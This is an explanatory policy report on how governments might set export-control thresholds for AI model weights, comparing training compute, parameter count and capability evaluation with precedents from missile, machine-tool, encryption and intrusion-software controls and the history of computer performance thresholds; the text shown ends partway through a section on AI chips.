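# Choosing control parameters for AI model weights: training compute, parameter count or evaluated capability

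## What is a control parameter, and why would model weights need one?

Export controls are laws that require a government licence to send certain goods, software and technology out of a country. They apply to weapons and to "dual-use" items, which are civilian products with military uses, such as machine tools, sensors and computer chips. Each government publishes a control list of the items that need a licence. Most entries name a kind of product and set a threshold for a measurable property, such as a missile's range or a chip's processing rate. The property and its threshold together make up the control parameter. Products on one side of the threshold need a licence, and the rest usually do not.

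AI model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are a recent and awkward candidate for such a list. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Department of Commerce office that runs American export controls, added an entry for the weights of certain advanced models, ECCN 4E091, through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS never enforced the rule, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. This also removed the entry for weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

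A government that wanted to try again to control model weights would first have to specify which weights it meant. The files behind a phone's predictive keyboard are model weights too, so a control list entry without a numerical threshold would cover them along with the world's most capable models.

### From list to licence

Under the US procedure, exporters do much of the work. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the Department of Commerce to keep the Commerce Control List and to require licences for the items on it, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. The licence requirement can apply when an item leaves the United States, moves from one foreign country to another, or changes hands inside a foreign country.

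Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). According to BIS's *Classify your item*, the first digit gives the broad category, the letter after it gives the product group, and the last three digits identify the particular entry. In 4A001, the 4 stands for computers and the A for equipment, as opposed to software or know-how.

Before shipping, the exporter has to find out whether any entry describes the product. It can ask the manufacturer, work out the classification itself, or request an official one from BIS. BIS instructions for such requests tell applicants to describe their product in terms of the "control parameters" of the likely entries. Once the exporter has the ECCN, it can look up why the United States controls the product, which destinations need a licence and which exceptions might apply. A product that fits no entry falls into a residual class called EAR99,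 and most EAR99 exports need no licence.

Suppose an entry covers industrial furnaces that reach more than 2,000 °C. The maker of an 1,800 °C furnace checks its own specification sheet, sees that the entry does not apply, and ships without any official review. The maker of a 2,200 °C furnace applies for a licence, and officials then look at the buyer and the intended use. Letting makers rule out their own products keeps the system cheap to run, but it depends on the maker knowing the temperature and on other people being able to measure it.

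According to the same BIS instructions, most controlled technology takes its status from the hardware it helps to make, so the plans for a furnace would be controlled using the furnace's figure. Model weights are not plans for a machine and have no such hardware figure, so an entry for weights needs its own figure.

Governments can also control exports of products that appear on no list, usually because of who will use them and for what. Officials call these powers "catch-all" controls. A government can go further and restrict a specific product by name. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each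 user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. Such an order needs no control parameter, but a company cannot consult it beforehand, whereas a published figure lets a developer work out whether the controls will apply months before a model is finished.

### Common lists, national laws

Much of what governments put on their lists comes from informal groups of exporting countries, known as regimes, and three of them matter here. The Wassenaar Arrangement, with 42 member states, covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods. The World Trade Organization (WTO) describes it as consensus-based, with decisions that bind its members politically. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) covers nuclear material and equipment, and dual-use products that could help a country build a nuclear weapon. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the G7 countries formed in 1987,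 now has 35 members. It covers rockets and drones, especially those that can carry 500 kg over 300 km, and the parts and know-how for them.

None of the three can issue or refuse a licence. The NSG says its guidelines are not legally binding in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which the International Atomic Energy Agency circulated on the group's behalf. Participating governments commit to apply the guidelines through national legislation, and each decides on its own licence applications. The MTCR works in the same way and has no regime-wide means of verifying compliance. When questions arise, its members consult each other bilaterally.

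An agreed entry therefore has legal force only once a member state writes it into its own law. In the UK government's *UK Export Control List* (2025), a code letter beneath an entry marks the regime it came from: W for Wassenaar, M for the MTCR, N for the NSG's dual-use list. The Brussels Times reported in *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) that the European Commission updated the EU list in September 2026 to match decisions taken in 2025 by Wassenaar, the NSG and another regime, the Australia Group. Entries take effect on different dates in different states, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page.

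This affects the choice of a figure because dozens of licensing offices, working in different languages and legal systems, have to use the same entry to classify the same product alike, with no common authority to settle disagreements. Offices in Tokyo and Rome would interpret a vague entry differently, and exporters would notice the difference.

### Weights, and three ways to measure them

These AI models are neural networks, programs that turn an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. Most of the weights are the numbers used as multipliers. They start out more or less random, and during training a computer runs the network on a huge number of examples, adjusting every weight slightly after each batch to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. GAO defines the trained weights as "numerical parameters" that make some operations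 count more heavily than others.

The developer stores the finished weights in files. Anyone who has the files and enough computing hardware can run the model, copy it, or train it further for a new purpose. Some developers keep the files on their own servers and let customers send in queries. Others publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Khawam stresses that once the files are published, the developer has lost control of them.

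The simplest measure of a model is its parameter count, which is how many learned numbers it has. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary portable drive.

AI engineers use "parameter" to mean one of the learned numbers inside a model, while export control officials use it to mean a technical property in a list entry, such as the temperature of a furnace. To avoid confusion, this report uses "control parameter", always in full, for the property in a list entry and "parameter count" for the size of a model.

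Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that the developer's computers performed to train the model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. Readers easily mistake these totals for speeds, since chip makers quote operations per second. Training compute is speed multiplied by time. If 10,000 chips each perform 10^15 useful operations a second, together they perform 10^19 a second and take 10^7 seconds, about 116 days, to reach 10^26 FLOP. Twice as many chips would reach the same total in 58 days.

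A capability evaluation tests what the finished model can do and scores it against a stated standard. For instance, evaluators might give a model a hundred programs with known security flaws and count how many flaws it finds. They also have to decide how much help to give the model, because it may find more flaws if it has software tools, a better-worded instruction, several attempts at each program or some extra training on similar tasks. The effort to bring out the most that a model can do is called elicitation, and an evaluation result applies only to a particular model with a particular amount of elicitation.

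### What a usable figure has to do

According to Evans (2009) in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, international export controls rest on three assumptions: that governments can know whom to direct controls against, control the transfer of technology between countries, and define the items to be controlled. A control parameter is an attempt to make the third assumption true. Wassenaar's members have published some guidance on when an item belongs on their control list.

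It fills less than a page of the compilation of best-practice documents that the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) put out. The item must first be a major or key element in the development, production, use or enhancement of military capabilities, which a footnote ties to the weapons on the Arrangement's own Munitions List. Members should then evaluate it against four criteria:

- foreign availability, that is, whether suppliers outside the member states offer the item;
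- whether governments can control its export effectively;
- whether it is possible to write "a clear and objective specification of the item";
- whether another regime already controls it, in which case Wassenaar should normally leave it alone unless its own purposes require extra coverage or its concerns differ.

The document does not rank these criteria or give a method for choosing a figure. For the Sensitive List, a subset of dual-use items that matter more to advanced weapons, the Wassenaar Arrangement adds only that members should develop thresholds "on a case-by-case basis". According to the IAEA paper, the NSG's dual-use list is worded narrowly to cover only items that are "significant" and "controllable".

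Wassenaar's criterion about specification bears more directly than its other three on the choice between training compute, parameter count and evaluation. The criterion about overlap with another regime concerns who should list an item. Effective control is difficult mostly because of the nature of weights, since a file is equally easy to copy whichever figure the entry uses. Foreign availability depends on what developers elsewhere have built, but also on the threshold, which determines which of their models count as comparable. China is not a member of Wassenaar, so a Chinese model above the threshold would count as foreign availability under the criteria.

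The criteria and the exporter's position together suggest six tests for any proposed figure. Test 1 comes from Wassenaar, and test 2 follows from the duty to classify an item before it ships. Tests 3 to 6 are a working list that draws on the reasoning behind the criteria, but no regime has adopted them.

1. It can be stated objectively. Two competent people who read the entry and examine the same model should arrive at the same answer.
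2. The exporter knows it before the transfer. The exporter of weights may be the developer, with full records of the training, or a company that obtained another firm's model, trained it a little further and holds nothing but the files.
3. An outsider can check it. A licensing officer who doubts a furnace maker's word can send for a thermometer. For weights there has to be some equivalent, or the control rests on trust.
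4. It tracks the danger. Governments do not care about hot furnaces for their own sake; temperature stands in for what a weapons programme could do with one. A poor stand-in puts harmless products under licence and lets dangerous ones through, possibly both at once.
5. It is hard to design around. If a furnace maker can cap its product at 1,990 °C with a setting that the buyer later removes, the entry has changed the paperwork and little else.
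6. It stays meaningful over time. A threshold is fixed on the day a government publishes it, and the technology goes on changing.

The tests can conflict. A figure may be easy to state and check because it is crude, and a crude figure may be a poor measure of the danger. This problem doesn't arise with the furnace, because the maker knows its temperature, an inspector can measure it, and it is roughly the property the weapons designer wants. Model weights may have no property with all three of these features.

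Training compute records what went into a model, so its value as a control parameter depends mainly on how well it predicts what the model can do, and on how many years a given total remains a good predictor. Parameter count is a property of the files themselves, but it is unclear whether larger models are reliably more dangerous. Capability evaluation tries to measure the dangerous ability directly, but an exporter and a sceptical official who test the same weights separately before the transfer might not get the same result.

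## How do existing regimes define what they control?

Control lists define items in four main ways. Some entries specify what a finished product can do, some a property a technician can measure, and some a design feature. A few state only what a product is for and contain no number. All four kinds have been on the lists for more than a decade, and each has a rough counterpart among the proposals for model weights.

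### Missiles: what the finished item could do

The first entry in the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) covers complete rocket systems that can deliver a payload of at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. The second applies the same thresholds to unmanned aerial vehicles. Both entries apply regardless of purpose, so the rocket entry covers ballistic missiles, space launchers and sounding rockets, which carry scientific instruments to high altitude.

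A rocket's range varies with its fuel load, flight path and the wind, so the members also agreed on how to calculate it. They use the maximum range the design allows with full tanks, on the trajectory that carries the rocket farthest, through a standard atmosphere with no wind. For a drone, they assume a one-way trip on the most fuel-efficient flight profile. They disregard operating restrictions and the limits of the data link, so a drone with enough fuel to fly 400 km has a range of 400 km even if its operator loses contact at 150 km.

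A rocket also flies farther with a lighter load, so under the annex governments take account of the ability to trade range for payload and vice versa. Suppose a manufacturer advertises a rocket that carries 300 kg over 450 km. If the same rocket could carry 500 kg over 310 km, it meets the entry despite its advertised payload. A long-range rocket with an understated payload would still be on the list, because a separate item covers rocket systems that reach 300 km with smaller loads.

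The definition of payload is more than two pages long and lists different items for each type of vehicle. A sounding rocket's recovery parachute counts as payload if someone could remove it without damaging the structure, presumably because the owner could then use that mass for something else.

Of the proposed control parameters for weights, capability evaluation is closest to the MTCR's approach. Officials who followed that approach would test a model with the best tools and prompts available (elicitation), just as the MTCR assumes full fuel tanks. They would treat the model's trained refusals of dangerous requests as removable, much like the parachute.

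Unlike a rocket's range, though, a model's capability cannot be calculated in advance. Engineers can work out the range from the rocket's mass, thrust and fuel, and a sceptical official can repeat the calculation from the same drawings. Nobody has a comparable formula for how well a model will find software flaws, so testers can only report the best result they obtained, and someone else may later get a better one from the same files. The missile figures have also kept their meaning since the regime's early years, because carrying half a tonne over 300 km is the same military achievement now as it was then.

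### Machine tools and motor drives: a property that a technician can measure

Most nuclear dual-use equipment has ordinary industrial uses, so members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group look for a measurement that separates the machines a weapons programme needs from the rest. Entry 1.B.2 of the group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) covers computer-controlled milling machines with a positioning accuracy better than 6 micrometres along any linear axis. The threshold for grinding machines is 4 micrometres.

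A figure of 6 micrometres means little unless everyone measures it the same way, so the entry cites a specific edition of a published standard, ISO 230-2. Wassenaar's members also list machine tools, but they use a different property, repeatability, which is how closely the tool returns to the same point each time it approaches from the same direction. A machine can be highly repeatable but inaccurate if it misses the target by the same distance every time.

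Under the notes to the Wassenaar-derived entry in the UK government's list, a builder may certify a whole model line instead of testing every machine. The builder selects five machines, measures each linear axis, and uses the average for each axis as the model's stated value. If a model falls outside the entry by 0.7 micrometres or less, the builder should have to reaffirm the value every eighteen months, so a product line that improves a little each year cannot cross the threshold unnoticed.

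The Nuclear Suppliers Group's entry for frequency changers concerns uranium enrichment more directly. A gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by spinning a gas at very high speed, and its motor needs alternating current at a much higher frequency than the 50 or 60 hertz of the mains. Entry 3.A.1 covers devices that supply such current if they meet three conditions together:

- a multiphase output of at least 40 volt-amperes, roughly the power of an old light bulb;
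- operation at 600 hertz or more;
- frequency control better than 0.2 per cent.

Factories use similar drives for fast spindles and pumps. Requiring all three conditions keeps many of these civilian drives off the list, although some meet all three.

Makers can cap a drive's output frequency in software, but the cap might later be removed, like the furnace's temperature limit. Under a note in the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025), a capped drive stays outside the entry only if lifting the cap would mean returning the drive to its manufacturer, or would take special software or a code that is itself on the list. The licence requirement then applies to the means of unlocking the drive instead of the capped drive itself.

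A similar note for weights would exempt a model whose dangerous abilities the developer had suppressed, if restoring them required an item on the control list. This might work for a model that stays on the developer's servers. But anyone who has the files of an open-weight model can train it further with ordinary tools, which a government could hardly add to the list.

### Encryption: a feature of the design

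Encryption controls are the closest the lists come to a numerical threshold for pure software. Category 5, Part 2 of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) covers products designed to keep data confidential with a symmetric algorithm whose key is longer than 56 bits. A symmetric algorithm uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble a message. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all.

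A 56-bit key has about 7 × 10^16 possible values. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found such a key in under three days. The usual minimum today is 128 bits, which gives about 5 × 10^21 times as many possible keys, so practically every phone, browser and payment terminal exceeds the 56-bit threshold.

The key-length threshold survives because an exemption, usually called the mass-market note, now determines whether most products need a licence. A product is exempt if the public can buy it from stock without restriction, the user cannot easily change its encryption, and the user can install it without substantial help from the supplier. The exporter must also give the authorities details on request. For many products, the effective control parameter is therefore how the supplier sells them. A messaging app and a custom-built encryption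 unit for a government ministry may use the same algorithm and key length, but only the second needs a licence.

The entry also has figures for public-key encryption, in which one key encrypts a message and another decrypts it. For methods that rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, the threshold is 512 bits. A 512-bit key of this kind is not hugely stronger than a 56-bit symmetric key, because attackers have much better methods than trying every key. The drafters therefore had to set a separate figure for each family of algorithms.

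Parameter count resembles key length in that the designer chooses it, the documentation usually gives it, and a competent person who holds the product can confirm it. It may also need a different threshold for each family of designs. The mass-market note would be harder to apply to weights. Its first condition would exempt the models that are easiest to obtain, but its second would bring the open-weight ones among them back under control, since users can change them at will.

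Wassenaar's members have had many chances to revise the encryption entry. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists lasers, cameras, seabed survey equipment and parachutes among the entries they updated that year, but does not mention encryption. The EU, however, extended the information-security part of its own list on 20 November 2026. The update added "certain libraries", according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from a company that sells export-compliance software.

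### Intrusion software: a purpose without a number

In 2013 Wassenaar's members added entries aimed at the commercial spyware trade. No obvious quantity separates spyware from other programs, so they defined it by what it does. Their definition, which the EU list reproduces, describes "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also either extract or modify data, or alter a program's normal execution so that it runs outside instructions.

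The entries cover the systems that generate, direct and deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They do not cover the intrusion software itself, as the law firm Akin Gump's note *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* points out. A company that sells the control console to a foreign police force is therefore exporting a listed item, but a traveller with an infected laptop is not.

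Security companies and researchers objected that the definition also described their own work. Symantec, FireEye and other vendors said it covered legitimate products such as endpoint security systems, which "hook" into a computer and modify its code, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. Researchers worried more about the technology entry. To show that a flaw is real, a researcher usually writes a proof of concept, a short program that exploits it. Sending one to a colleague abroad could have counted as exporting technology for the development of intrusion software.

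Just Security had raised a similar problem for regulators. Countries that adopted the wording would have to write rules that covered FinFisher, spyware sold to governments, but not root kits, information about vulnerabilities, or the auto-updaters that install new versions of ordinary programs. An auto-updater follows outside instructions to change what a computer runs. It differs from spyware mostly in having the owner's consent, which does not show in the code.

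The US Department of Commerce proposed its version of the rule in 2015, received a flood of hostile comments and withdrew it. American negotiators went back to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017. In the preamble to its eventual rule of October 2021, the U.S. government described three significant changes that came out of those talks:

- The hardware and software entries now refer to "command and control" of intrusion software, a narrower phrase that fits tools for malicious use more closely.
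- The technology entry no longer applies to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", that is, to reporting flaws so that someone can fix them and to dealing with attacks.
- The software entry no longer applies to products that only deliver updates, if the owner or administrator of the receiving system authorises them and the result is not itself intrusion software or a listed tool.

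Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who took part in the renegotiation, called the progress "substantial and important" in The Hill. She told CyberScoop that researchers working on disclosure and incident response would no longer have to worry about needing a licence to share their tools abroad.

The changes removed the worst of the problem, but they did so by making classification depend on the transfer. The same proof of concept is exempt when a researcher sends it to the software's maker for repair, but may need a licence when the researcher sells it to a broker. Experts who examine only the file cannot tell which case applies. In February 2022, BIS published at least 30 questions and answers on the American version (BIS, 2022). One deals with penetration-testing software, which companies use to test their own networks by attacking them, and whether it belongs under the encryption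 or cybersecurity entries when it has functions of both kinds.

An entry for "models capable of offensive cyber operations", with no test or score attached, would have the same weakness. Its scope would depend heavily on the phrase linking the model to the use, as the definitions in the MTCR annex show. Under the annex, equipment is "specially designed" for a missile only if it has no other function or use. It is "capable of" a use if it is suitable for it, even if nobody configured it for that purpose. Any memory circuit built to military specification, for example, is "capable of" operation in a guidance system. A general-purpose model that also writes letters and translates text is not specially designed for offensive cyber operations, but many models are capable of them to some degree. "Specially designed" would therefore cover almost no leading model, while "capable of" would need a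 numerical threshold to set the level of capability at which control begins.

### Borrowed thresholds

Most software and know-how on the lists is controlled only if it relates to hardware that meets a set threshold. For instance, entry 1.E.1 of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers technology for the development, production or use of the rockets and drones in the first two entries, so plans for a vehicle are covered only if the vehicle meets the range and payload thresholds.

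Wassenaar's General Technology Note controls only technology that is "required" for a listed item, so that the control doesn't cover every document about a listed machine. The European Commission's list defines required technology as only the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or extending the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". For a milling machine, this includes the method of finishing the guide rails precisely enough to reach the control threshold, but not the wiring diagram for the warning light. Required technology stays under control even when the recipient intends to use it for an uncontrolled product.

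Software entries usually make the link to controlled equipment with the phrase "specially designed or modified for". The MTCR annex extends this to upgrades by controlling both missile guidance sets accurate to 3.33 per cent of range or better (about 10 km at a range of 300 km) and software that improves a less accurate set to that level. Occasionally, technology has a lower control threshold than the equipment it is used to make. The 2022 Wassenaar list controlled computers above 70 units of adjusted performance, but it controlled technology for making computers above 24 units.

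The computers that run model weights are a poor basis for defining controls on the weights, because weights contribute nothing to the computers' design or manufacture, and the same server can run both a harmless model and a dangerous one. Wassenaar does list "neural computers", with no numerical threshold, but the definition covers machines whose hardware can itself adjust the connections between its components. It does not cover an ordinary processor running a neural network as a program.

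A listed weapon might serve as the host instead, on the argument that a model which helps engineers design a missile contains technology required for missiles. The word "required" makes this difficult, because an official would have to identify the portion of the weights that is peculiarly responsible for the missile's performance. What the model has learned about rocket engines is mixed in with everything else it has learned.

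It is uncertain whether model weights count as software or technology. The MTCR defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute or convert into executable form, whereas weights are numbers that a program reads. It defines technology as specific information required for the development, production or use of a product, which fits a blueprint better than a trained network. BIS classified weights as technology in its short-lived January 2025 entry, 4E091 (the E denotes technology), and had to write a threshold specifically for that entry.

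### What is already public

The Wassenaar Arrangement and the MTCR both exclude technology and software "in the public domain". The MTCR's members define this as material made available without restrictions on further dissemination. A copyright notice does not disqualify material. The exclusion covers published encryption software, although Wassenaar's separate exemption for retail software does not.

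The exclusion exists because a licence requirement achieves little when the buyer can download the same file elsewhere. If weights count as software or technology, the exclusion would normally exempt an open-weight model, however high it scored on any control parameter. A government that wanted to control such a model would have to write an exception into the entry.

The definition leaves two uncertainties. Some developers publish weights under terms that limit who may use them or pass them on, and limits on passing them on look like restrictions on further dissemination. The definition also describes material that is already available, so it does not settle whether a developer needs a licence to publish. This hardly matters for most listed items, because companies have little reason to give away their production secrets, but it matters for weights because publication may be the only time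 they are transferred.

### Comparing the four kinds of definition

The table rates the existing entries against the six tests for a usable control parameter. The ratings are judgements about how each entry works for its own product, and the last row gives the nearest equivalent for weights.

| Test | Missile range and payload | Machine-tool accuracy and drive frequency | Encryption key length | Intrusion software |
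|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objective statement | Good, with long definitions | Good, with a fixed procedure | Good | Poor |
| 2. Exporter knows it before transfer | Good | Good | Good | Mixed; depends on recipient and purpose |
| 3. Outsider can check it | Good, by calculation | Good, by measurement | Good, by inspection | Poor |
| 4. Tracks the danger | Good | Fair; many civilian machines qualify | Poor; nearly everything qualifies | Fair since 2017 |
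| 5. Hard to design around | Good | Fair; depends on controlling the unlocking tools | Good | Uncertain |
| 6. Stays meaningful over time | Good | Fair; civilian machines improve | Poor | Good; no figure to outgrow |
| Nearest equivalent for weights | Capability evaluation | Training compute, loosely | Parameter count | Capability evaluation without a pass mark |

Missile controls do well on every test because engineers can calculate the quantity that worries governments. The 56-bit threshold for encryption still passes the tests of clarity and verification, but it is no longer a useful filter because almost all encryption now falls on the same side of it.

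Training compute is the hardest of the three candidates to match with a precedent. Like machine-tool accuracy, it is a general-purpose figure that stands in for a military use, and both need an agreed procedure before two people can arrive at the same figure. But an inspector can measure accuracy on the finished machine, whereas training compute is the amount of work that went into making the model, and none of the entries above classifies a product that way. The closest existing figures for computing describe how fast a machine or a chip can calculate, and governments have several decades of experience with those.

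## What happened when computers and chips were controlled by a fixed number?

From 1991 to 2006, exporters classified computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), a speed rating in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They calculated the rating from the machine's design, without running a program. A higher rating meant greater raw speed, but not necessarily better performance on a given task, as GAO noted in *Export Controls* (1998).

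At first the rating had little effect. There were only a few supercomputers in the world, and American firms made almost all of them, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a study for the US Congress. Japan was the other major producer, and the two governments had coordinated their sales since 1984. In 1993 the United States raised the threshold in that agreement to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan objected and raised it only to 1,500.

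### Ten years of rising thresholds

In January 1996 the US government sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Exports to tier 1, mostly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences, while tier 4, which included Iran and Libya, could buy practically nothing. The dispute was over tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Israel and 46 other countries. The threshold for these countries initially depended on whether the buyer was civilian or military. In its *Export Controls* testimony, GAO said this distinction was particularly troublesome in China because exporters had to decide for themselves which type of buyer they were dealing with.

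The table gives the main thresholds. Dates from 1999 onwards refer to the announcement or the Wassenaar agreement, and the changes often took effect months later. The last three rows use weighted teraflops (WT), the unit that replaced MTOPS.

| Date | Licence threshold | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | US definition of a high-performance computer |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | US definition of a high-performance computer |
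| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS (military users 2,000) | US exports to tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS (military users 6,500) | US exports to tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian users | US exports to tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all users | US exports to tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | US exports to tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | US exports to tier 3 |
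| December 2005 | 0.75 WT | Wassenaar list |
| Before December 2021 | 29 WT, after several steps | Wassenaar list |
| December 2021 | 70 WT | Wassenaar list |

For civilian buyers in tier 3, the threshold rose 27-fold in the six years to January 2002, an average of about 73 per cent a year. For military buyers it rose 95-fold, more than doubling each year on average. But the 1996 figures stood for three and a half years before the White House announced five increases in thirty months.

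*Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), gives "continuing technological advancement in the computer industry" as the reason for the changes. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, so many would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 threshold.

Officials mostly chose each new figure by looking at what manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000 the industry expected eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, and the government set the threshold at 28,000. The 2002 threshold of 190,000 matched a popular server configuration with 32 Itanium processors.

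A threshold chosen this way is a poor measure of danger. The National Defense Authorization Act for 1998 required the president to report on every militarily significant use of computers below a proposed new threshold. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) compared the president's August 2000 report with a study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce Departments. The study listed 172 military applications run on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and the president's report mentioned 22. Forty-seven of the 172 had run on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range the government was about to release to civilian buyers.

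In May 2000, GAO's *Challenges and Changes For Controls on Computer Exports* had made the more basic complaint that the executive branch had never clearly stated which security interests it was protecting at each level of performance. GAO's *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002) criticised the increase in the threshold to 190,000 on similar grounds, because the justification focused on how available such computers were.

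### Clusters of ordinary machines

Raising the threshold could not deal with clusters. A cluster is a set of ordinary computers that split a large calculation over a network. Each machine may be well below the threshold, so a buyer can import them one by one without a licence and then connect them.

By May 1999, Commerce's own technical advisers had reported clusters of readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. A year later, the threshold for China and Russia was 28,000. GAO's report included photographs of a cluster at Clemson University in South Carolina and another at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. Analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, wrote that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, added that clusters were easier to build than to operate,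 because staff without a vendor's software had to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective and that MTOPS was "outdated and invalid" for deciding which computers needed a licence. The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out how fast the machine fetched data from memory and how its parts were connected. In 1997 a group of officials, academics and industry representatives had found that the performance of delivered systems differed from their ratings by a factor of two.

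By the end, MTOPS also failed the test of whether a control parameter can be stated objectively. BIS's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) reports that some calculations required confidential details of a computer's design, and that experts had difficulty agreeing on the answer even with those details.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called for an end to MTOPS in 2001. So did the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which wanted no successor because it thought no single figure could measure a system's performance. President Clinton supported ending the controls on high-performance computers that January, but the 1998 Act required him to keep them. McLoughlin and Fergusson also report three arguments for MTOPS: it gave everyone a common classification, governments could raise the threshold, and nobody had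 produced a clearly better measure.

### Adjusted peak performance

The United States and Japan proposed a replacement in 2005, and Wassenaar's members accepted it unanimously that December. Adjusted peak performance (APP) counts only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long, the kind that scientific simulations use. Its unit, the weighted teraflop, is a trillion such operations a second after a weighting for the type of processor. For a computer with *n* processors:

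APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

R is a processor's peak rate, calculated as its clock frequency multiplied by the number of 64-bit results it produces per cycle. W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other kind. The weights differ because vector machines came much closer to their peak speed on real work. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes 0.3 as a rough approximation.

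BIS's guide works through an AMD Opteron processor that runs at 2.6 billion cycles a second and produces two results per cycle:

- The peak rate R is 2.6 × 2 = 5.2 billion operations a second, or 0.0052 teraflops.
- One processor therefore scores 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156 WT.
- A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 1,024 of these processors scores 1.6 WT, more than twice the threshold of 0.75.

If a university instead buys 256 ordinary servers, each with four of the same processors, and connects them by Ethernet, it also has 1,024 processors. But the rules for APP exclude combinations connected by standard networks, so the whole cluster scores the same as a single server, 0.006 WT. The Cray's specially designed network makes it more useful for some calculations, but probably not 256 times more useful.

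The new formula left out clusters. BIS acknowledged the reason when it explained that it had set the threshold partly in recognition of Chinese clusters already among the world's 500 fastest computers. Governments could still control the specialised machines at the top of the market, and they stopped trying to control the rest.

APP was a clear improvement in drafting. According to the guide, a rating for export control has to be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit and expressed as a single number. Exporters could usually calculate APP from published specifications. If an owner could later pay the manufacturer to make a machine faster, the machine was rated at its speed when shipped, and its APP was recalculated if the manufacturer raised that speed. This is more lenient than the missile rules, which assume full fuel tanks.

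The security case for the threshold remained weak. In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO found that the justification for the new figure did not fully meet the 1998 Act's requirements either.

### From 0.75 to 70

The threshold soon started rising again. BIS notices in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* record increases after the members' meetings of December 2009 and 2015. By 2021 the threshold was 29 WT, and that December the members agreed to raise it to 70 WT.

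BIS's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains the last step, from 29 to 70 WT. Servers with 32 processor sockets were close to 29 WT and would probably exceed it with the next generation of chips, and banks, hospitals and genetics laboratories wanted more of them. The members expected 70 WT to leave enough room for "a few years' growth". BIS predicted no change in the number of licence applications, since the increase only matched advances in technology.

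The threshold rose from 0.75 WT in December 2005 to 70 WT in December 2021, a 93-fold increase in sixteen years. It grew by about 33 per cent a year on average, doubling roughly every two and a half years. The threshold still appears to be 70 WT, because the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), which covers the EU's adoption of Wassenaar's December 2024 list, shows only an editorial change to a note in the computer entry.

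With each increase, officials also had to find every other rule that used the old figure. In 2006 BIS reported that a limit of 500 MTOPS from the mid-1990s was still in a section on processing times for licence applications because officials had repeatedly overlooked it. The 1998 Act still requires a report to Congress before any change to the "composite theoretical performance level", a measure that BIS abandoned in 2006. The Commerce Secretary sent such a report in January 2023 to justify a threshold in weighted teraflops, and the American increase took effect that March, fifteen months after Wassenaar's decision.

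### AI chips and the A800

APP also excludes arithmetic on shorter numbers, a limitation that mattered little in 2006. Its designers left this arithmetic out deliberately, because cheap processors did a great deal of it for sound and video, which inflated their MTOPS ratings. AI developers later found that neural networks train well with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A chip that performs only short arithmetic has an APP of zero, however useful it is for AI.

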